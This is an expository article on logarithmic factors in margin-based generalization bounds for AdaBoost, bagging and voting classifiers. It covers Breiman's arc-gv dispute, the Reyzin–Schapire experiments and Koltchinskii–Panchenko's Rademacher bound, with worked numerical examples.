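# Logarithmic factors in margin bounds for boosting and ensembles, and whether tight generalization bounds explain generalization

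## Boosting, voting and what a generalization bound promises

Generalization is a model's ability to do well on examples it was not trained on. A generalization bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on the model's error on new data from the same source as its training data. The limit holds with high probability over the choice of training data, and it depends on quantities measured on that data or fixed beforehand. Theorists have proved many such bounds for boosting methods, which combine many rough prediction rules into one accurate vote, and for ensembles more broadly, which pool the predictions of several models.

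Since 1997, the leading bounds for voting classifiers have depended on margins, which measure how decisively the vote favors the correct label on each training example. For almost thirty years, rival margin bounds differed mainly by logarithmic factors, such as ln n, which grow slowly with the number n of training examples. These factors determined which summary of the margins seemed to matter and whether AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, makes the best possible use of its data. In a related dispute that began in 2017, researchers disagree about whether a bound explains why a large neural network generalizes, even when the bound is close to the network's actual error.

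### Training error and true error

Here, a classifier is a rule that gives every input one of two labels, +1 or −1 (spam or not spam, say). Its training error is the fraction of the n training examples it mislabels. Its true error is the probability that it mislabels a new example. We can compute the training error from the data, but the true error depends on the unknown source of the data, so we can only estimate or bound it.

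The theorems assume that the training examples are drawn independently from one source and that new examples come from that same source. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal and then applied to Twitter. Both are in English, but accuracy can change dramatically, and a bound computed on the newspaper text does not apply to the tweets.

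The classical theorems also assume nothing about the distribution that the examples come from. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) requires a generalization bound to hold for every distribution, every sample size and every failure probability δ. With probability at most δ, the training sample is so unrepresentative that the bound fails. The bound has to cover even the worst possible distribution, which is one reason it can be far above the error on an ordinary data set.

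### The bound for a finite class

Suppose somebody fixes a classifier before seeing any data. Each training example then yields a 0 if the classifier is right and a 1 if it is wrong, and the training error is the average of n independent values whose expectation is the true error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, limits the chance that the average falls short of its expectation by t or more to exp(−2nt²). Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

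true error ≤ training error + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With a million examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.0012, or about an eighth of a percentage point.

A learning algorithm breaks the premise because it picks its classifier after looking at the data. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after each candidate takes one trial shot. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and take a better archer's place. For the same reason, *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) cautions that the formula above does not automatically apply to a classifier trained and scored on the same sample.

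The usual repair is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. Let H be a finite set of |H| classifiers, fixed before the data arrive. Allow each of them a failure probability of δ/|H|. Hoeffding's inequality then holds for each one with ln(|H|/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), and the chance that it fails for any of them is at most |H| · δ/|H| = δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in H satisfies

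true error ≤ training error + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Since the inequality holds for all of H at once, it holds for whichever classifier the algorithm returns. Theorists call this strategy uniform convergence. The added term depends on the size of H only through its logarithm, so choosing freely among 10,000 classifiers (ln|H| ≈ 9.2) raises it only from 0.0012 to 0.0025.

A better bound is available when the algorithm finds a classifier with no training mistakes at all. Take any classifier whose true error exceeds t. The chance that it gets all n independent examples right is at most (1 − t)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−tn). By the union bound, the chance that any such classifier in H survives the sample is at most |H| · exp(−tn). Setting this equal to δ gives

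true error ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With the same million examples and 10,000 classifiers, the limit is now 0.000012, about two hundred times smaller than the added term of 0.0025. The square root disappears because the proof only has to show that a bad classifier is unlikely to get every example right, rather than estimate an error rate to within some accuracy. Zhao (2026) derives both forms this way in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Halving a square-root bound takes four times as much data, while halving a linear one takes only twice as much. An extra factor of ln n, which is 13.8 for a million examples, makes a linear bound 13.8 times larger, but under a square root it makes the bound 3.7 times larger.

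### Infinite classes, VC dimension and vacuous bounds

The finite-class bound can hold and still be useless. Seldin imagines a learner that predicts from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day of the month. There are 2n students, the sample consists of n random draws, and H contains all 2²ⁿ possible assignments of "even" and "odd" to the students. Some member of H fits the sample perfectly. The learner can only guess for the students it has not seen, who make up at least half of the total, so its expected true error is at least 1/4. The bound for this class is above 0.8, which is worse than the error of 0.5 from tossing a coin.

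Such a bound is vacuous, a term that *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) uses for any bound that does not guarantee a lower error than guessing labels at random. Many bounds for neural networks are even weaker. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) gives the example of a guarantee that a network will misread fewer than 500% of new handwritten digits.

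Most classes of interest are infinite, so a bound cannot rely on counting their members. It can instead count the patterns of labels that a class can produce on the n training points, because there are only finitely many patterns and classifiers with the same pattern have the same training error. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the size d of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can separate some sets of three points under all eight labelings, but no set of four points under all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. The number of adjustable parameters is a poor guide to d. In Zhao's counterexample, the class of rules that take the sign of sin(ax) has a single parameter, a, but infinite VC dimension, because a sine wave of high enough frequency can match any labels on suitably chosen points.

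If d is finite, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of label patterns on n points to (en/d)^d once n exceeds d, where e ≈ 2.718. The logarithm of this limit, d · ln(en/d), replaces ln|H|, which is how a logarithm of the sample size first enters the theory. For d = 10 and a million points, it is about 125, compared with about 693,000 for the logarithm of the number of all possible labelings.

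*When Is Accuracy Evidence?* writes out one version of the resulting bound with its constants:

true error ≤ training error + √( (8/n) · (d · ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)) ).

With d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.033 for a million examples. For a thousand examples it is 0.73, which makes the bound vacuous.

### Bagging, AdaBoost and deep ensembles

A voting classifier combines simple classifiers from a set H, called the base class. It gives the base classifiers non-negative weights that sum to 1 and predicts the label with more total weight. Methods for building voting classifiers vary in how they get the base classifiers to make different predictions.

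Bagging, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, trains each voter on a random resample of the training set, drawn with replacement, and gives all voters equal weight. The voters differ because each resample leaves out roughly a third of the examples. Each voter is trained independently of the others.

Boosting builds its voters in sequence. It grew out of a question by Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant: can one turn a method that is only slightly better than guessing into one that is as accurate as desired? The slightly-better method is a weak learner. On any reweighting of the training data, a weak learner with advantage γ returns a classifier whose weighted error is at most 1/2 − γ; with γ = 0.1, that means an error of at most 40%. Robert Schapire showed that the answer to the question is yes. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line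 learning and an application to boosting*, then derived AdaBoost, which *Explaining AdaBoost*, a review chapter, ranks as the first practical boosting algorithm. Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, sets out its steps:

1. Give each of the n training examples the weight 1/n.
2. Call the weak learner on the weighted examples. It returns a base classifier.
3. Add up the weights of the examples that this classifier gets wrong. The sum is its weighted error ε.
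4. Give the classifier the vote weight α = ½ · ln((1 − ε)/ε). A classifier at ε = 1/2 would get no vote, and the weight grows as ε falls.
5. Multiply the weight of every example that the classifier got wrong by exp(α) and of every example it got right by exp(−α). Rescale so that the weights again sum to 1.
6. Repeat from step 2 for T rounds, then predict with the α-weighted vote of all T classifiers.

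If the first classifier gets three of ten examples wrong, then ε = 0.3 and α ≈ 0.42. The weight of each misclassified example rises from 0.10 to 0.167, and the weight of each of the others falls to 0.071. The three mistakes now carry exactly half of the total weight, as a round's mistakes always do after step 5. The first classifier is therefore no better than chance on the new weights, so the weak learner has to return a different one.

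AdaBoost's training error falls because each round lowers an upper limit on it. Before the rescaling in step 5, the weights sum to 2√(ε(1 − ε)), which is 0.917 in the example. The product of these sums over all rounds equals the average of exp(−yF(x)) over the training set, where y is the correct label and F(x) is the α-weighted sum of the votes. Every example that the final vote mislabels contributes at least 1 to this average, so the product is an upper limit on the training error. If ε never exceeds 0.4, each round multiplies the limit by at most 2√(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.98, and after 677 rounds the limit is below one in a million. AdaBoost then makes no mistakes on a training set of a million examples.

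Deep ensembles are closer to bagging than to boosting. A practitioner trains several neural networks of the same design separately, usually on the same data but from different random starting values, and averages their outputs or lets them vote. Each network is strong and can often fit the training set on its own.

### Margins and the complexity ratio

Whether a vote is right is a yes-or-no matter, but a vote can be right by a little or by a lot. The margin of a voting classifier on an example is the weight of the votes for the correct label minus the weight of the votes against it. It runs from −1, when every voter is wrong, to 1, when every voter is right. Three voters with weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 might do the following on four training examples:

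| Example | Voter A (0.40) | Voter B (0.35) | Voter C (0.25) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | 1.00 |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50 |
| 3 | wrong | right | right | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 |
| 4 | right | wrong | wrong | 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 |

The vote is wrong only on the fourth example, so the training error is 1/4. It is right on the third example, but the margin is narrow because the heaviest voter is wrong. The margin loss at θ is the fraction of training examples whose margin is at most θ. Here it is 1/4 at θ = 0.1 and 2/4 at θ = 0.3.

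Høgsgaard verifies that after AdaBoost runs for ln(n)/γ² rounds with a weak learner, every training margin exceeds γ/2. With γ = 0.1 and a million examples, this takes about 1,380 rounds, roughly twice as many as it takes to reach zero training error.

Margins enter the bounds for votes through one quantity. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*, compare results from 1998 onwards, and in all of them the size of the base class, the margin and the sample size appear together as

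C = ln|H| / (θ²n),

or d / (θ²n) for an infinite base class of VC dimension d. Call C the complexity ratio. The 1/θ² in it has the same origin as the sample size of an opinion poll: to tell which side leads an electorate by a margin θ, one has to ask on the order of 1/θ² voters, however many there are. A clear vote therefore behaves like a small committee, and C compares the cost of choosing that committee from H with the number of examples.

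The bounds differ in the logarithm that multiplies C. A numerical example for comparing them has n = 1,000,000 training points, a margin and a weak-learner advantage of 0.1 each (ignoring the factor of two between them), and a base class of 10,000 classifiers, so ln|H| ≈ 9.2. Then θ²n = 10,000 and C ≈ 0.00092. For an infinite base class with d = 10, C is almost the same, at 0.001. The example sets all unknown constants to 1 and omits the small term for δ. A bound for votes without low-margin points is linear in C, while one that allows a sizeable margin loss contains the square root of C.

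| Logarithmic factor | Its value | Linear form | Square-root form |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.0009 | 0.030 |
| ln(θ²n / ln\|H\|) | 7.0 | 0.0064 | 0.080 |
| ln n | 13.8 | 0.0127 | 0.113 |

All six values are informative at this sample size. With only 10,000 examples, C is 0.092. Without a logarithm, the linear form gives 0.09 and the square-root form gives 0.30, both below the error rate of random guessing. With the factor ln n, they give 0.85 and 0.92, both vacuous.

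### What O-notation hides, and two meanings of "tight"

Setting constants to 1 helps compare logarithms but guarantees nothing about a real classifier, because most of these theorems use O-notation, which leaves the constants unstated. An error of O(√(d/n)) is at most some fixed number times √(d/n), and that number may be 2 or 2,000. Because it does not depend on d or n, it matters less in comparisons as n grows without limit, but it can still matter for real data sets, which are finite.

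*Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2021) compares Vapnik's classical bound, which contains √(ln(n/d)), with a later one that removes the logarithm through a proof technique called chaining. Chaining introduces a leading constant of 24, so Vapnik's bound stays smaller until its logarithm reaches about 776, at around 10³³⁵ · d examples. The paper also derives a bound that keeps the logarithm and has small constants. At a million examples and d = 50, this bound is more than 30 times smaller than the chaining bound, which is vacuous below about 100,000 examples.

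The chaining bound is nevertheless tight in one common sense. An upper bound on the error is a matching bound if some worst case attains it up to a constant factor. Theorists show this by proving a lower bound. They construct a data distribution, and for votes also a base class, on which some classifier's error is, with a fixed positive probability, at least a constant times the same expression. Nobody can then improve the upper bound in general by more than a constant factor while using the same quantities. The titles of Høgsgaard's paper and of Larsen and Schalburg's paper use "tight" in this sense. It concerns the form of the expression, including its logarithms, and the hard case in the construction may not resemble any real data set.

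A bound is numerically tight when its value for an actual model is close to that model's test error, the error on examples held back from training. Gastpar and colleagues use tightness in this sense. For neural networks, PAC-Bayes bounds have come closest to it, though they cover a random choice among models instead of a single model. The simplest way to get a numerically tight bound is to test the finished classifier on held-back examples, which requires no theory of model classes. With 10,000 such examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the held-back error. Gastpar and colleagues object that such a measurement comes after the fact and gives little insight into why an algorithm generalizes, whereas a VC-type bound, where it is not vacuous, predicts behaviour across a wide range of conditions.

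## 1997–2006: The margin explanation of boosting and Breiman's objection

In the paper that introduced AdaBoost, Freund and Schapire also bounded the true error of its vote. After T rounds with a base class of VC dimension d, their bound has the form

true error ≤ training error + Õ( √(Td/n) ),

where Õ is O-notation that hides logarithmic factors along with the constants. T enters because each round makes another choice from the base class, and the proof counts every vote that T choices can produce. Take the running example of a million training examples with d = 10, and set the constants and logarithms to 1. The added term is 0.01 after 10 rounds, 0.12 after 1,380 rounds and 1 after 100,000 rounds. AdaBoost makes no training mistakes after 677 rounds in this example, so from then on the bound can only get worse. Theorists read this as a forecast of overfitting, in which a model fits its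 training data ever more closely and does worse on new data.

The forecast was usually wrong. Harris Drucker and Corinna Cortes noticed this first, followed by Ross Quinlan and by Breiman (1998) in *Arcing Classifiers*. The standard illustration comes from Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) in *Boosting the Margin*. They used 20,000 randomly distorted images of capital letters in 20 fonts, 16,000 for training and 4,000 for testing. A single decision tree mislabeled 13.8% of the test images, and bagging 1,000 trees reduced this to 6.6%. AdaBoost, with the same kind of tree, had no training errors after five rounds, when its test error was 8.4%. By round 1,000, the vote contained more than two million tree nodes and still fit the training data perfectly, but its test error had fallen to 3.1%.

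Training error was zero from round 5 on, but the margins kept changing. With 26 possible labels, the margin is the weight of the votes for the correct letter minus the weight of the votes for the most popular wrong one. After five rounds, 7.7% of the training images had a margin below 0.5, and after 100 rounds none did. Schapire and colleagues proposed that AdaBoost's extra rounds widen the margins, and that wider margins lead to lower true error.

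### The 1998 bound and its proof

To support the second half of this explanation, they proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every voting classifier satisfies

true error ≤ margin loss at θ + O( √( (ln n · ln|H|) / (θ²n) + ln(1/δ)/n ) )

for every θ > 0. The number of rounds does not appear. The inequality holds for all values of θ at once, so one can look at the margins first and then pick the θ that gives the smallest total. It also holds however the vote came about, so it covers bagging as well as boosting.

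The proof replaces the vote f by a smaller committee, which is simple enough for a union bound:

1. Treat the vote's weights as probabilities and draw N voters from H, with replacement. A base classifier with weight 0.4 takes about 40% of the places. Let g be the unweighted vote of the N drawn classifiers.
2. There are at most |H|^N such committees. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, the probability that g's margin on a new example is at most θ/2 exceeds the fraction of training examples where this happens by at most about √(N ln|H| / (2n)), for all committees at once.
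3. Suppose f is wrong on a new example, so that its margin there is 0 or less. Either g's margin is at most θ/2, which step 2 covers, or the average of the N draws has overshot its expected value by more than θ/2. The chance of such an overshoot is at most exp(−θ²N/8).
4. On the training set, g's margin can be at most θ/2 while f's margin exceeds θ. This requires an equally large error in the other direction, and its chance is again at most exp(−θ²N/8).

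Adding the pieces gives

true error ≤ margin loss at θ + 2·exp(−θ²N/8) + √( N ln|H| / (2n) ),

apart from small terms for δ and for the choice of N. The committee exists only in the proof, so N can take any value. A small committee is a poor copy of the vote, while a large one makes the union bound expensive. In the running example, with θ = 0.1 and ln|H| ≈ 9.2, the two costs are as follows:

| Committee size N | Cost of rounding | Cost of the union bound | Sum |
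|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.573 | 0.068 | 0.641 |
| 2,000 | 0.164 | 0.096 | 0.260 |
| 4,640 | 0.006 | 0.146 | 0.152 |
| 10,000 | 0.000 | 0.215 | 0.215 |

Schapire and colleagues set the committee size N to about 4θ⁻² · ln(n/ln|H|), which is 4,640 here and close to the best choice. The ln n arises because a committee of about 1/θ² voters already has a fair chance of getting one example right, but it has to be larger by a factor of ln n to reduce the chance of an error to the size of the other term, which shrinks like 1/√n. Larsen and Schalburg removed much of the logarithm in 2025 by keeping two terms that this proof drops.

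With all constants set to 1, the bound adds √(ln n · C) ≈ 0.113 to the margin loss, or 0.152 with the constants from the proof. The older bound, with ln|H| in place of d, also gives 0.113 after 1,380 rounds, because 1,380 is θ⁻² ln n, the size of the committee. The older bound keeps growing as voters are added and reaches 0.96 after 100,000 rounds, while the term in the margin bound stays the same because it depends on the size of the committee rather than the number of rounds.

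For an infinite base class, the proof uses the Sauer–Shelah lemma to count label patterns instead of classifiers. This adds another logarithm, so the added term becomes √( d · ln²(n/d) / (θ²n) ). In the running example, this term is 0.36, three times the value for a finite class with almost the same complexity ratio.

### Evidence for the explanation

The first half of the explanation is that AdaBoost widens margins, and Schapire and colleagues proved this too. Their argument extends the one for training error. The fraction of training examples with margin at most θ is no larger than the product, over all rounds, of

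2·√( ε^(1−θ) · (1 − ε)^(1+θ) ),

where ε is the weighted error of that round's base classifier. At θ = 0 this is the limit on training error from before. If every ε is 0.4, each round multiplies the limit by 0.980 at θ = 0 and by 0.990 at θ = 0.05, so margins of 0.05 take about twice as many rounds to secure as correct answers do. The factor stays below 1 only for θ up to about 0.1, the weak learner's advantage, and the theorem guarantees nothing about larger margins.

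Experiments on satellite images and vehicle silhouettes showed a similar pattern. With full decision trees, boosting and bagging both classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly on every data set, but boosting left far fewer examples with margins near zero and had lower test error. It also gave the easiest examples smaller margins than bagging did. After 1,000 rounds of bagging, as many as half of the training examples had a margin of 1, whereas boosting's largest margins stayed well below that. These curves come from single runs on three data sets, so they show that margins and test error moved together, but not that the margins caused the difference in error.

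A constructed example makes a stronger case that the size of the margin matters. Let each base classifier predict one label at a single point and the other label everywhere else, and add the two classifiers that always give the same answer. For any n training examples, a vote of 2n of these classifiers gets every example right. The vote only memorizes the examples and learns nothing about new points, so training error alone cannot distinguish it from a good vote. On each example, the correct label wins by only 2 votes out of 2n, so the margin θ is 1/n. The base class has VC dimension d = 3, so the complexity ratio d/(θ²n) equals 3n and the margin bound is vacuous, as it should be.

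Breiman argued instead that boosting works mainly by reducing variance, the part of a classifier's error that comes from the chance makeup of its training sample. Schapire and colleagues tested this with decision stumps, which are decision trees with a single split. On the artificial data set ringnorm, boosting cut the error of stumps from 40.6% to 12.2%, while the variance rose under both definitions they tried. They did not check whether the rise was statistically significant, but the large drop in error clearly came from something other than lower variance.

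The margin bound could explain the shape of the error curve, but it gave no usable estimate of the test error in any of these experiments. Schapire and colleagues called it very loose, and calculated that for a base class of a million classifiers it becomes meaningful only with tens of thousands of training examples. For the letter data, the trees had about 2,000 nodes each, and roughly half of these were tests. The 16 features took 16 values each, which allowed up to 240 possible tests at a node. The logarithm of the number of such trees is therefore at least 5,000 by a rough count, while θ²n is only 4,000 even with θ = 0.5. The ratio of the two is above 1 before any logarithmic factor multiplies it, although the actual test error was 3.1%.

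### Breiman's sharper bound

Breiman accepted the terms of the argument and pushed it further. In *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms* (1999), he proved a bound for votes whose margins are all positive, in terms of the smallest one. Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues, in *On the Margin Explanation of Boosting Algorithms*, restate it with its constants. If θ is the smallest margin on the training set and R = 32 · ln(2|H|) / (θ²n), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

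true error ≤ R · ( ln(2n) + ln(1/R) + 1 ) + (1/n) · ln(|H|/δ).

The theorem requires θ to be greater than 4√(2/|H|), which is 0.057 in the running example.

The square root disappears for the same reason it does in the finite-class bound when a classifier makes no training mistakes. With constants set to 1, the remaining term is C · ln n ≈ 0.013, the square of the 0.113 from the 1998 bound.

Grønlund, Kamma and colleagues (2019) explain in *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers* why Breiman concentrated on the smallest margin. If θ in the 1998 bound is set to the smallest margin, the margin loss is zero and the bound becomes √(C ln n). Breiman's bound, computed from the same margin, is much smaller. If margin bounds are evidence of what drives the error, the sharper bound should be better evidence, and it depends on the margins only through the smallest one. An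 algorithm that made the smallest margin as large as possible should then outperform every other way of boosting.

One of the two weak points in this inference is that a single outlier can make the smallest margin tiny. Suppose one of the million examples has a margin of 0.001 and all the others have margins above 0.1. The 1998 bound allows θ = 0.1, so the outlier contributes one millionth to the margin loss, and the bound adds only 0.113 to that loss. Breiman's bound has to use θ = 0.001, which gives a complexity ratio of 9.2 and makes the bound vacuous.

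Breiman's bound is sharper in the sense that it shrinks faster as n grows. In the running example, his bound with its actual constants comes to 0.60, which is worse than random guessing, while the 1998 bound with the constants from its proof comes to 0.15. Breiman's bound is smaller only above roughly 22 million examples, and the experiments in this dispute used between a few hundred and about 20,000.

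### arc-gv and its results

Breiman built the algorithm that his argument called for and named it arc-gv. He described boosting as a game in which one player picks training examples and the other picks a weighted vote, aiming for the largest possible margin on the chosen example. A base classifier's edge is the weight of the examples it gets right minus the weight of those it gets wrong, or 1 − 2ε. By the minimax theorem, the largest minimum margin that any vote can reach equals the best edge available on the hardest weighting of the examples. A weak learner with advantage 0.1 always finds an edge of at least 0.2, so some vote has a margin of at least 0.2 on every training example. This is twice what the 1998 theorem guarantees for AdaBoost, and doubling the margin cuts the complexity ratio to a quarter.

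arc-gv follows AdaBoost step by step, except that it subtracts ½ · ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) from each vote weight α, where ρ is the smallest margin of the vote so far. If ρ is 0.2, a classifier with ε = 0.3 gets a weight of 0.22 instead of 0.42, and one with ε = 0.4, whose edge is exactly 0.2, gets no weight at all. A classifier has to have an edge above the current smallest margin to count. If each round picks the classifier with the largest edge, the smallest margin converges to the largest value possible.

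Breiman compared AdaBoost and arc-gv over 100 rounds. He used decision trees pruned to a fixed number of leaves so that both algorithms would have equally complex base classifiers. The most striking results came with 16-leaf trees, where arc-gv had higher margins across the whole distribution but higher test error on almost every data set. He concluded that the margin explanation was incomplete.

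Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the experiment. They needed 500 rounds before arc-gv's margins were clearly higher. Their data sets were breast cancer diagnoses, radar returns from the ionosphere, DNA splice sites and two sets of handwritten digits (1 against 7, and 4 against 9). The results are averages over ten random splits of the data, and depth is the length of the longest path in a tree:

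| Data set | Test error, AdaBoost | Test error, arc-gv | Smallest margin, AdaBoost | Smallest margin, arc-gv | Tree depth, AdaBoost | Tree depth, arc-gv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 3.04% | 0.61 | 0.64 | 7.86 | 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46% | 7.69% | 0.77 | 0.97 | 7.23 | 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96% | 1.76% | 0.88 | 0.95 | 7.41 | 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04% | 2.38% | 0.49 | 0.53 | 6.70 | 7.39 |
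| Splice | 3.18% | 3.45% | 0.42 | 0.46 | 6.67 | 7.12 |

Breiman's finding held on all five data sets, though some of the gaps are small. On the breast cancer data, which had 69 test cases per split, arc-gv made 21 mistakes over all ten splits and AdaBoost made 17. The digit results are more reliable because each split had 5,000 test images. In telling 1s from 7s, arc-gv made about 88 mistakes per split and AdaBoost made 48.

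These results don't contradict the theorems, because both bounds are upper bounds on the error, and an algorithm with a smaller bound can still have a higher error. Both bounds were also vacuous here. The digit images had 14 × 14 pixels with four brightness levels, which allows 588 tests at each node, and a 16-leaf tree makes 15 tests. The logarithm of the number of possible trees is at most about 123. With 1,000 training examples and a smallest margin of 0.49, C · ln n is about 3.5. Breiman's experiment refuted the informal rule, drawn from the theory, that whatever raises the margins lowers the error.

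### Deeper trees

Reyzin and Schapire replied that Breiman had not fully controlled for the complexity of the base class, which the margin bounds also depend on. He had controlled only the number of leaves, and arc-gv's trees were deeper than AdaBoost's on all five data sets. A deep tree makes some of its decisions after a long chain of splits, so those decisions rest on few examples and are more likely to reflect chance patterns in the sample. On the breast cancer data, the average depth of AdaBoost's trees settled early in the run, while that of arc-gv's trees kept rising for about 200 rounds.

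To measure the effect directly, they compared each tree's training error with its test error. The gap was wider for arc-gv on all five data sets, by between 0.1 percentage points (digits 1 and 7) and 1.0 (ionosphere), which modestly supports their account. Arc-gv's individual trees also had lower test errors than AdaBoost's on every data set, so any harm from the extra depth appeared only when the trees voted together.

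They also linked depth to the bound through |H|, because there are fewer 16-leaf trees of limited depth than 16-leaf trees in general. But limiting depth barely reduces ln|H|, because it restricts a tree's shape and not the tests at its nodes, which account for most of the count. Of the roughly 9.7 million shapes of binary tree with 16 leaves, about 1.5 million have depth 7 or less, so dropping the depth limit adds only about 2 to a logarithm of roughly 120. On the digits 4 and 9, arc-gv's higher smallest margin reduces the complexity ratio by about 15%, while the extra shapes raise it by less than 2%, so the bound still favors arc-gv. Depth may well be why arc-gv did worse, but ln|H| is too crude a measure to capture its effect.

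### The rematch with stumps

A cleaner test uses base classifiers that cannot differ in complexity. Reyzin and Schapire ran both algorithms for 100 rounds with decision stumps and averaged over 100 trials:

| Data set | Test error, AdaBoost | Test error, arc-gv | Smallest margin, AdaBoost | Smallest margin, arc-gv | Average margin, AdaBoost | Average margin, arc-gv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
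| Breast cancer | 4.29% | 4.15% | −0.06 | −0.01 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Ionosphere | 9.58% | 10.27% | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.10% | 1.12% | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 6.28% | 6.38% | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Splice | 6.79% | 7.22% | −0.07 | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

The individual stumps overfit about equally under both algorithms, so complexity no longer distinguished the two. AdaBoost had lower test error on four of the five data sets, though by less than a percentage point. arc-gv had the higher smallest margin on three data sets, and AdaBoost's small lead on the other two disappeared when the algorithms ran longer. AdaBoost's average margin was two to four times arc-gv's on all five. Without deeper trees, arc-gv had raised the margins of its few worst examples at the expense of the margins of nearly all the rest.

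Reyzin and Schapire took this as support for the 1998 bound, which depends on the whole distribution of margins. At any θ above the smallest few margins, AdaBoost has the lower margin loss, so the bound favours AdaBoost, which performed slightly better. Their stump experiment removed the contradiction that Breiman had found, but it could not confirm the margin explanation, because arc-gv's margins were not better overall. A decisive test needs a base class of fixed complexity on which arc-gv gets higher margins throughout. Reyzin and Schapire also tried base classifiers other than stumps but found no such case, and they left open whether one exists.

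Wang and colleagues considered the reply incomplete for two further reasons. The average margin does not appear in the 1998 bound, so a higher average does not by itself imply a smaller upper bound on the error. Breiman had also argued from a sharper bound than the 1998 one. Wang and colleagues wrote that showing AdaBoost has better margins in some looser sense does not answer him unless some bound based on the margin distribution is always at least as sharp as his.

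Their own experiments covered ten data sets, again with stumps, for 500 rounds. arc-gv reached a higher smallest margin on nine of them but had a lower test error on only one. AdaBoost had a lower test error on eight, by at most one percentage point, and the two tied on one. This is the most direct evidence against the smallest margin as a guide to test error. It counts against Breiman's inference more than his theorem, because the theorem does not apply to votes that misclassify training examples, and the smallest margin was negative for both algorithms on eight of the ten data sets.

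Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a bound that uses the whole distribution of margins and never exceeds Breiman's. They proved one, and Gao and Zhou (2013) proved another, the kth margin bound, in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting*. The kth margin bound depends on exactly the same quantities as the 1998 bound.

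## 2002–2020: Sharper margin bounds and the first proofs of their limits

Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2002) removed the factor ln n from the 1998 bound in *Empirical margin distributions and bounding the generalization error of combined classifiers*, eleven years before Gao and Zhou's work. Their bound always contains a square root. Gao and Zhou's kth margin bound keeps ln n but becomes linear when few training examples have small margins, so each bound is smaller for some votes. In 2019 and 2020, theorists proved that any bound based only on margins must contain some logarithmic factor.

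### The 2002 bound

The 1998 proof needs ln n because it replaces the vote by a committee, which has to be large enough to copy the vote closely. Koltchinskii and Panchenko did without the committee. They measured how flexible the set of all votes is, using its ability to fit pure noise. Take n random inputs x₁, …, xₙ and label each one by a fair coin toss, εᵢ = +1 or −1. The average of εᵢf(xᵢ) is 1 if f matches every toss and close to 0 if f has nothing to do with them. The Rademacher complexity of a class F is the expected size of the best match in the class:

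R(F) = E[ max over f in F of | (1/n) Σ εᵢ f(xᵢ) | ].

With n = 1,000,000 inputs, a single fixed classifier has a complexity of 0.0008, and a class that can label the inputs in every possible way has a complexity of 1. A finite class H has a complexity of at most √(2 ln(2|H|)/n), which is 0.0045 for 10,000 classifiers. A class of VC dimension d has a complexity of at most a constant times √(d/n), with no logarithmic factor.

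The set of all votes over H has exactly the same Rademacher complexity as H itself. A vote's match with the coin tosses is a weighted average of its voters' matches, and a weighted average cannot exceed the largest value in it. By this measure, voting adds no ability to fit noise, however many voters take part. The rest of the proof brings in the margin:

1. Replace the yes-or-no error by a ramp, a function of the margin that is 1 at margins of 0 or less, falls in a straight line and reaches 0 at θ. The true error is at most the ramp's expected value on a new example. The ramp's average on the training set is at most the margin loss at θ.
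2. Consider the largest gap, over all votes, between these two ramp values. Changing one training example moves it by at most 1/n, so with high probability it exceeds its expected value by no more than a small multiple of 1/√n.
3. The expected gap is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the votes after the ramp. The proof compares the training set with a second, imaginary sample. Swapping an example between the two samples changes nothing on average, and the coin tosses decide which examples to swap.
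4. The ramp has slope 1/θ, so it stretches differences between votes by at most that factor. It raises the complexity by at most 2/θ.

For a θ fixed in advance, this gives

true error ≤ margin loss at θ + (4/θ) · R(H) + a small term for δ.

Replacing the 4 with an 8 and adding another small term makes the inequality hold for all θ at once. In O-notation, the main term is √C, where C is the complexity ratio. This term is 0.030 in the running example, compared with 0.113 for the 1998 bound. For an infinite base class with d = 10, it falls from 0.36 to 0.032, although the paper calls the change a slight improvement.

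Constants also affect which bound is smaller. With 10,000 base classifiers and a million examples, the bound without the logarithm is still larger than the 1998 bound. Its complexity term, (4/θ) · R(H), is about 0.18, compared with 0.15 for the corresponding term in the 1998 bound, using the constants from its proof.

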